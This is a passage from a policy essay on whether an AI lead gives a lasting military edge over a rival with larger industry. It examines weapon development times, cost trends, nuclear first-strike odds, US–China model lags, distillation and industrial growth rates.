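Better design could save time in later stages too. GAO attributes delays to immature technology, faulty software and poor test results, among other causes. Suppose testing takes three years because the first two rounds, each lasting a year, reveal faults that engineers have to correct. An AI that found those faults before anyone built a prototype would save two years, even if no test ran any faster.

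Starting with proven technology also helps. The F-15EX fighter did so and reached full-rate production within five years. But 18 of 40 programmes on a procurement path meant to take no more than five years began with immature technology, and an entirely new kind of weapon would almost certainly do the same.

Simulation might replace some tests. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* cites an AI weather model that runs 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations, and compares weather to the complex physics that weapon designers must simulate. But a weather model can learn from decades of measurements, and nobody has comparable data on a new kind of weapon before testing it.

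GAO's averages also come from peacetime procurement in one country, where programmes often fix their requirements years in advance. A government that feared for its survival might accept a less reliable weapon much sooner.

### Missiles that fly within months

Some companies already get from an idea to a flight test in a few months. Divergent (2025), a Californian firm that 3D-prints structures for cars and missiles, reports that a new cruise missile, RAACM, first flew 16 weeks after design began. The first printed parts were ready after ten weeks. Divergent (2026) later announced that Venom, an autonomous strike aircraft it developed with Mach Industries, had taken 71 days.

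These figures come from the manufacturers and measure the time to a first flight, whereas GAO measures the time until troops can use a weapon. Venom is a demonstration aircraft that reused electronics and simulation software from earlier aircraft. It is also unclear how much AI contributed. Divergent attributes RAACM's fast development to AI-driven design, 3D printing and robotic assembly, and its announcement of Venom does not mention AI.

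The printing may matter as much as the design software, because it shortens the step from a finished design to production. According to Axios' *America's arsenal of tomorrow* (2026), a Divergent printer can switch from missile parts to parts for a McLaren sports car with no changeover time. Each printer can make hundreds of missile airframes a year. At 300 airframes each, 34 printers could make about 10,000 a year, although each missile would still need an engine, a guidance system and a warhead from elsewhere.

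The finished missiles cost $200,000 to $500,000, compared with $2 million to $6 million for older types. These examples of fast development have therefore made mass cheaper without making it irrelevant. A rival with good factories and adequate AI could probably use the same methods, and might gain more from them than the AI leader does.

### From cheap thinking to finished products

Software is a useful test of whether faster design leads to more finished products, because it needs no factory. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier.

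Developers who adopted every generation of AI coding tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases (finished versions). In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use.

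They attribute the difference to people, who still have to review and approve what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In the equation that Kording and Marinescu use, this corresponds to $\rho = -3$. If both inputs have equal weight and human effort stays fixed, even unlimited AI raises output by at most 26 per cent:

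$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-1/3} \approx 1.26$$

This limit lasts only as long as people do the later steps. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent, so the newer tools did add something. If AI could also review the code reliably, releases might rise much further. But the later steps in making a missile include firing engines and handling explosives, which are harder to automate than reviewing code. The number of releases is an imperfect measure of military value, since one excellent weapon can matter more than 100 ordinary ones.

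Another obstacle is that each improvement may take more research than the one before. If the research needed doubles each time, a thousandfold increase in research yields only about ten more improvements. Ten improvements of 10 per cent each would make a weapon 2.6 times as effective, whereas ten that each doubled its effectiveness would make it about 1,000 times as effective. The value of a huge AI research force therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much each one improves the weapon.

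AI has already overcome such a slowdown in some fields. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a Los Alamos paper, estimates that at the pace of progress before 2016, scientists could not have accurately predicted the shapes of the most complex proteins until the 2070s. AlphaFold, an AI system, already can. AI also identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, when researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year. These are strong examples of sudden progress, but a promising material still has to be turned into armour or a radar-absorbing coating that a factory can make at a reasonable price.

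### Better weapons usually cost more

In 1979, the Pentagon official Norman Augustine found that the price of American fighter aircraft had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910. He joked that by 2054 the entire defence budget would buy one aircraft, which the air force and navy would have to share. This trend became known as Augustine's law.

CSIS updated his figures in 2024. The F-35 cost an average of $140 million by the time it entered service in 2016, although Sharp's later comparison uses about $80 million. A crewed successor was expected to cost about $300 million. The Pentagon planned to buy 86 fighters in the 2025 financial year, 72 per cent fewer than in 1985.

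If the price of an aircraft rises tenfold, a fixed budget buys a tenth as many. To keep the force as strong as before, each aircraft must be 100 times as effective under the square law, or ten times under the linear law. The increase needed in practice is smaller because defence budgets have grown and CSIS does not adjust its prices for inflation. Even so, AI that improves weapons may add little to the strength of the whole force if their prices keep rising.

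Cheap drones can follow the same pattern. The air force hoped that a forerunner of its robotic wingmen would cost $3 million. Eight years later, it expected to pay $25 million to $30 million for each wingman. An AI that constantly suggested useful improvements could make this problem worse if officials accepted all of them.

Higher quality does not have to cost more. CSIS cites a 2009 DARPA study that found cars and computer chips had improved enormously with almost no increase in price. CSIS partly blames the rising cost of fighters on mergers between defence companies, contracts that reimburse whatever a company spends, and the way the Pentagon sets requirements. Better design software would not fix any of these.

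Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects AI to reverse the trend, possibly cutting the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. He points to the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. AI might do much of this work.

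The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes mainly on production. If AI made everything else free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by about two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale thinks this is possible because research and testing also make components expensive. A sensor that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

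His argument works better for weapons that a country builds in small numbers. If a missile costs $1 billion to develop and $200,000 to build, development adds $1 million to the cost of each missile when the country builds 1,000, but only $10,000 when it builds 100,000. Cheaper research would therefore save proportionally more for a country that buys a few advanced missiles than for one that buys huge numbers of simple ones.

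### A new class of weapon

A new weapon makes numbers irrelevant only if the enemy cannot overcome it by sending more of what it already has. Axios has reported on an electromagnetic weapon that disables a drone swarm in seconds. If one pulse disables every drone in its path, sending 100 close together gains the attacker no more than sending ten.

A rival with adequate AI could respond by spreading its drones out. Suppose the weapon needs ten seconds to deal with the drones coming from one direction, and drones reach their target a minute after coming within range. The weapon can then cover six directions, so if equal groups arrive from 12 directions at once, half get through. Timing such an attack takes only modest software. The rival could also shield its drones' electronics, which would raise their price, or use ballistic missiles instead.

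The weapon's range is also limited, because the intensity of the beam falls with the square of the distance. Doubling the range with the same antenna takes about four times the power, so such a weapon may protect a base but not a country. Superhuman engineering could make the most difference by discovering much better power sources or antennas, which could extend the protected area.

So far, the public evidence of AI-assisted engineering mostly concerns components. According to the Los Alamos paper, NASA uses AI to help design parts of complex systems, and chip companies use it to arrange circuits. More convincing evidence for the compounding case would be an AI-designed weapon that worked on a new principle, passed realistic tests and remained effective after opponents had studied it.

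### Disabling hardware through cyber attack

To exploit a software flaw that many weapons share, an attacker needs access to the systems, and the effect has to last long enough to matter in the battle. To disable a whole arsenal, the attacker has to do this to many kinds of equipment at the right moment.

Lohn notes that cyber attacks have played a limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and many of the experts he reviews consider the effects of past attacks small and reversible. AI could help attackers, who may need only one success, but it could also help defenders, who can watch their own networks, rearrange them and prepare to recover.

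Burdette and his co-authors at RAND argue that AI may favour defence in the long run because defenders can use it to remove software flaws before deployment. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and the defender's AI finds 99 per cent of them. The attacker has to find one of the remaining ten. An attacker with similar AI may overlook the same ten, but one with much better AI may find most of them.

RAND's argument is therefore most persuasive when the two sides have similar AI. It also depends on defenders installing the repairs. Mass is cheaper if drones can be stored for years, but a drone that has spent five years in a warehouse may still run five-year-old software. A rival with a large stockpile would have to keep updating that software as attackers' AI improved.

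The rival could also use different software in different weapons. Suppose it has 10,000 drones, and the attacker has an even chance of finding a usable flaw in any one type of software. If all the drones run one type, the rival has an even chance of losing the whole force. If they are split equally between five types with unrelated flaws, the average loss is still 5,000, but the chance of losing all of them falls to about 3 per cent. The rival would have to maintain five programs instead of one, and would lose some of the savings from mass production.

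### Neutralising nuclear forces

Katzke and Futerman list removing a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons as one condition for a decisive military advantage. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the security analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani describe three ways to do it: destroy the rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences strong enough to stop the response.

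Submarines are the hardest targets in a first strike. Pimpale thinks satellites could detect them by the faint wakes they sometimes leave on the surface when moving, or with lasers that reach depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow them. He thinks the main obstacle is the cost of enough satellites and drones, which AI could greatly reduce.

Winter-Levy sees harder physical problems in finding submarines. Seawater blocks most of the signals that people use to find things elsewhere, and submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. Underwater drones have limited endurance and trouble communicating. A state could also hide its submarines' movements by jamming sensors or playing recorded submarine noise underwater.

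One side can gain a temporary advantage. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But Winter-Levy cites research by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Lalwani acknowledges that very rapid AI progress could change their assessment.

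A first strike also has to succeed against almost every target. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing just one submarine could be disastrous. Suppose a rival has ten submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and each attack succeeds or fails independently. The table shows the attacker's chance of destroying them all, before and after the rival doubles both numbers.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 110 | Chance of destroying all 220 |
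|---|---|---|
| 99% | 33% | 11% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 80% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 98% |

With a 99 per cent success rate against each target, the strike would probably fail. Having more targets helps the rival, but better AI could offset that advantage. If the attacker cuts its failure rate to a tenth, the rival needs about ten times as many targets to restore its original chance that something survives. The rival might do better to find a new way of hiding, since one that worked could protect all its submarines.

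Missile defence would let the attacker miss a few targets. Pimpale considers a system with tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. At any moment, most would be over the wrong part of the world. If one in 20 were within reach of a launch, 20,000 interceptors would provide 1,000 shots.

He illustrates the economics with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, defence becomes much cheaper than attack. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and he predicts a tenfold one, which would only make the two costs equal. The rival might also use its adequate AI to make its missiles cheaper, and decoys could force the defender to fire several interceptors for each real warhead.

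Leaders would still have to trust the AI enough to risk their cities. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Nobody could fully test its accuracy in advance, because even if it had tracked every launcher in an exercise, the rival could be keeping its best decoys for a real war.

A rival could respond by adding launchers, moving them more often or using more kinds of delivery system. The Los Alamos paper says constant innovation along these lines could probably always preserve the ability to retaliate, although it might cause an arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that states afraid of losing their weapons may also put them on hair-trigger alert, making those states more likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack.

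These reactions could begin long before a successful first strike is possible. Government Executive (2018) quotes a RAND report's conclusion that even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles could substantially weaken a state's sense of security. The leader in AI might therefore face a larger nuclear arsenal on higher alert well before it could destroy that arsenal.

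## Which gap closes first, in AI or in hardware

The state that leads in AI needs time to build a large arsenal, and its rival, which has larger factories, needs time to improve its AI. If the rival catches up in AI first, it will have good AI as well as more weapons. If the leader catches up in hardware first, the rival will no longer have an advantage in weapons to offset the leader's better AI.

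### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the AI gap compare closed American models, which only their developers control, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so their lag is a fair approximation of China's. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures how long ago the best closed models reached the level of the best open-weight ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes a similar comparison, as does the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists some newer results.

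| Source and date | Model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General index of many tests | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including mathematics and software | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
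| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber attacks | 6 to 7 months |

A lag in months is only a rough guide to how much worse a model is. The four-month lag in May corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on a set that CAISI had fixed in advance, which included some unpublished tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that results can overstate the gap, because some companies that host Chinese models may run them badly.

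The most favourable recent figure for China probably also reflects the limits of public tests. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the best Chinese model was only 3 per cent behind its American rivals on a test called LiveBench, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. But that model ranked sixth, so that 3 per cent covered several places. When the leading models all score about the same, a test is a poor measure of the gap between them.

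Harder tasks can reveal a larger difference. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in a web browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in. The best American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

The lag may now be growing. Just Security puts the average since 2023 at about seven months, and cites an estimate that the United States controls 74 per cent of the world's high-end computing power for AI and China 14 per cent. In November 2026, Washington announced further limits on chip sales to China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need 12 months or more if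 it loses all access to computing power abroad. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimates that the lag might reach nine months at most.

China's other strengths may not make up for a shortage of chips. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that power is of little use for AI without advanced chips and memory. She also doubts that talent and data would make up for the shortage. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

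None of this shows China's lag in AI shrinking to zero, but a rival that needs only adequate AI can remain behind as long as it reaches that level by the time war begins.

### Copying and theft

A rival can shorten the lag through distillation, which means training its models on the outputs of better ones. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) explains that the rival's developers then avoid much of the expensive work of discovering what the better model has already learned, even if its owner keeps the weights secret.

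The NSA, CISA and FBI claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models for distillation since late 2024, making their development significantly faster and cheaper. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a normal technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

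Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to the Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip*, which draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. But it can transfer selected skills to smaller models that cost less to run, so it suits a military that wants adequate AI in many places better than one that wants to overtake the leader.

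A rival that relies on distillation also has to wait for the leader to release its models. If the leader keeps its best model private, the rival has no outputs to copy. Elbaum recommends something close to this, giving the Pentagon exclusive access to breakthrough models for a period before their public release. But AI companies earn money by selling access, so long delays would be expensive for them.

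Stealing a model's weights would close the gap much more suddenly, because the thief gets the whole model, even if the leader never released it. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and would fall behind again unless it could develop or steal the next one. Wildeford points out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that copying a model also helps with developing the next one, because developers increasingly use AI to do AI research.

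### When a few months become a large gap

How much a seven-month lag matters depends on how fast AI is improving. One measure of this, used in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*, is the length of cyber task, in human working time, that the best models can complete on their own. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The table shows what a seven-month lag means at these rates and at some faster, hypothetical ones.

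| Time for task length to double | How much longer the leader's tasks are |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 2.8 times |
| 2 months | 11 times |
| 1 month | 128 times |
| Half a month | about 16,000 times |

An intelligence explosion would move the leader down this table while the lag in months stayed the same. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi already sees a mild form of this. He guesses that Kimi K3 is about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, but adds that "the months are denser now".

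A model that can work alone for 128 times as long does not give its owner 128 times the military power. The rival's AI would also go through the same acceleration seven months later if it had enough chips. If progress then slowed near some limit, the rival would nearly catch up again. The leader might therefore have a vastly better AI for only a few months, which is long enough to launch a cyber attack but probably not to build a fleet.

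### From the laboratory to the troops

A lead in AI research can disappear before the technology reaches the armed forces. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, examines why, using autonomous drones as its main example. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, interviewed American officials, Ukrainian soldiers and people in the defence industry.

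He finds that American forces use AI mostly for narrow jobs, such as processing intelligence. AI greatly increased the speed and scale of air strikes on Iran, but did not bring strategic success or change how the United States fights. Drones still need a lot of help from their pilots. He blames habits formed during decades of military superiority, slow politics and bureaucracy, and a weakened industrial base.

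Steckler expects a war with China to remove most of these barriers, because leaders would fund research generously, shorten reviews and accept more risk. But to make autonomous drones in huge numbers, the United States would still have to develop substitutes for Chinese components. It would also have to change its doctrine, units, training and supply chains to use the drones well. He warns that the war might end before the United States could do all this.

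Steckler argues that cutting the Pentagon's testing could discourage adoption of AI, since soldiers will not rely on systems they don't trust. He wants better testing, more technical talent in combat units and a greater willingness to drop failed projects quickly.

A military that adopts AI slowly can easily waste a seven-month lead. Suppose the leader's forces take two years to put a new model into use, while the rival's take one. The leader's troops would be using AI two years behind the frontier, while the rival's would be only 19 months behind it (seven months of lag plus 12 months of adoption).

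It is unclear whether China's military adopts AI faster. Wildeford cites an analysis of more than 9,000 of its requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. They show that it wants AI for command, intelligence and targeting, but not whether its troops can use it. Steckler thinks software is simpler to build and spread than autonomous drones. The American lead in AI should therefore help with planning and cyber operations sooner than with weapons.

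### Who builds more

The hardware gap is harder to measure because the public figures measure different things. Ukraine's factories make 4 million drones a year, mostly small, short-range ones. The US Army's figure of 50,000 is what one service buys in peacetime. The American plan for 340,000 drones by 2027 is a target for total deliveries, not annual output.

Ukraine's annual output is 80 times the US Army's annual purchases and about 12 times the entire American delivery target. The gap in production capacity is smaller, because American factories would make more if the government ordered more, though the United States would first have to solve the problem of components.

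China doesn't publish how many military drones it makes, but it dominates the market for hobby drones and makes the parts that Steckler thinks the United States cannot yet replace. It could therefore probably match Ukraine's 4 million if it chose to. This inference from China's industry shows that the potential gap is large, but not how large the actual gap is.

Even an accurate count would cover only one class of weapon. Most small drones cannot cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. They could attack landing craft near a beach, but an attacker striking from across the strait would need missiles, aircraft or long-range drones like the Shahed. A country can be far ahead in small drones and still be behind in all of these longer-range weapons.

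Production of these weapon classes also grows at different speeds. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and its wartime output doubled in about two years or less. A replacement Patriot interceptor takes about three and a half years to arrive. A leader might therefore close the gap in cheap drones well before the gap in advanced missiles.

### How fast automated industry could grow

AI might make factories grow much faster. *Explosive growth from AI automation* considers whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold. If growth rose from 3 per cent a year to 30, output would double every 2.6 years instead of every 23. That would be extraordinary for a whole economy, but Ukraine's drone production has recently grown even faster, because a country can expand one industry quickly by moving people and materials from others.

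Davidson and Hadshar estimate faster growth for their industrial explosion. They think AI that directs human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories using today's physical technology could then make enough robots and equipment to double their own number about once a year. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

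These estimates rest on strong assumptions. The yearly doubling requires AI that can do all the mental work in industry and robots that can do the physical work. It also requires mines, power stations and chip factories to expand at the same pace, since a shortage of any one would slow the rest. The estimate for tiny machines depends on technology that nobody has built and on a comparison with biology.

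The first stage might even favour the rival, since AI that directs workers adds more output in a country with more workers and factories. A leader would gain on its rival only by using such AI earlier or better, or by moving to robots sooner.

### When the leader's output catches up

Suppose the leader makes a tenth as many weapons as its rival each year. Robot factories of the kind Aschenbrenner predicts double its output every year, while the rival's doubles every three. If $G$ is the rival's initial advantage in output, and $d_L$ and $d_R$ are the doubling times of the leader and the rival, their outputs are equal after

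$$t = \frac{\log_2 G}{1/d_L - 1/d_R}$$

years. Here $\log_2 10$ is about 3.32, and the lower part of the fraction is $1 - 1/3$, so the leader catches up in about five years. The answer is very sensitive to the growth rates.

| Rival's initial advantage | Leader's output doubles every | Rival's output doubles every | Years until outputs are equal | Case it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 6 months | 3 years | 2 | Compounding |
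| 10 to 1 | 1 year | 3 years | 5 | Depends on when war begins |
| 80 to 1 | 1 year | 3 years | 9.5 | Saturation |
| 10 to 1 | 1 year | 18 months | 10 | Saturation |
| 10 to 1 | 2 years | 3 years | 20 | Saturation |
| 10 to 1 | 1 year | 1 year | never | Saturation |

The leader may not need to match the rival's output. Under the square law, if each of its weapons is four times as effective as the rival's, it needs only half as many. In the five-year example, its output reaches half of the rival's after about three and a half years. If each weapon is nine times as effective, it needs only a third as many, and its output reaches that level after about 2.6 years. Better weapons therefore shorten the wait, as do faster factories.

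Stocks lengthen the time needed to close the hardware gap, because each side enters a war with everything it has already built. When the two sides' outputs become equal after five years, the rival has still built about twice as many weapons since the start. The totals become equal after about seven years, or almost seven and a half if each side also began with a stock worth five years of its initial output.

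But old weapons lose value, which helps the side that is growing faster. If decoys, jamming or new designs make every weapon useless after two years, only the last two years of production count, and the leader's usable stock catches up in less than six years.

The rival's factories have grown slowly for years. But if it is only seven months behind in AI, it may soon be able to run its factories the same way the leader does. Suppose the leader's output starts doubling yearly, and the rival's does the same after a delay. The rival's proportional advantage in output then shrinks only during the delay and stays constant afterwards.

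| Delay before the rival's factories grow as fast | Rival's lasting advantage in output |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 7.6 to 1 |
| 3 years | 2.5 to 1 |
| 5 years | none |

At these rates, a lead in AI models as short as today's would hardly change the hardware gap. To catch up in hardware within seven months, the AI leader would have to double its output about every two months, far faster than Davidson and Hadshar expect from robot factories with current technology.

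But the rival could lag much further behind in industry than in models. It would need robots, chips to run them and experience using them, none of which it can download. A country with 14 per cent of the world's high-end computing power might have the right software and still be unable to run enough copies of it. If export controls slowed the growth of the rival's factories for five years, the leader could close the hardware gap even if its models were never more than a few months ahead.

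The leader would also need those years to be peaceful. Two years into the five-year example, the rival still makes four times as many weapons as the leader, and it might choose to fight then.
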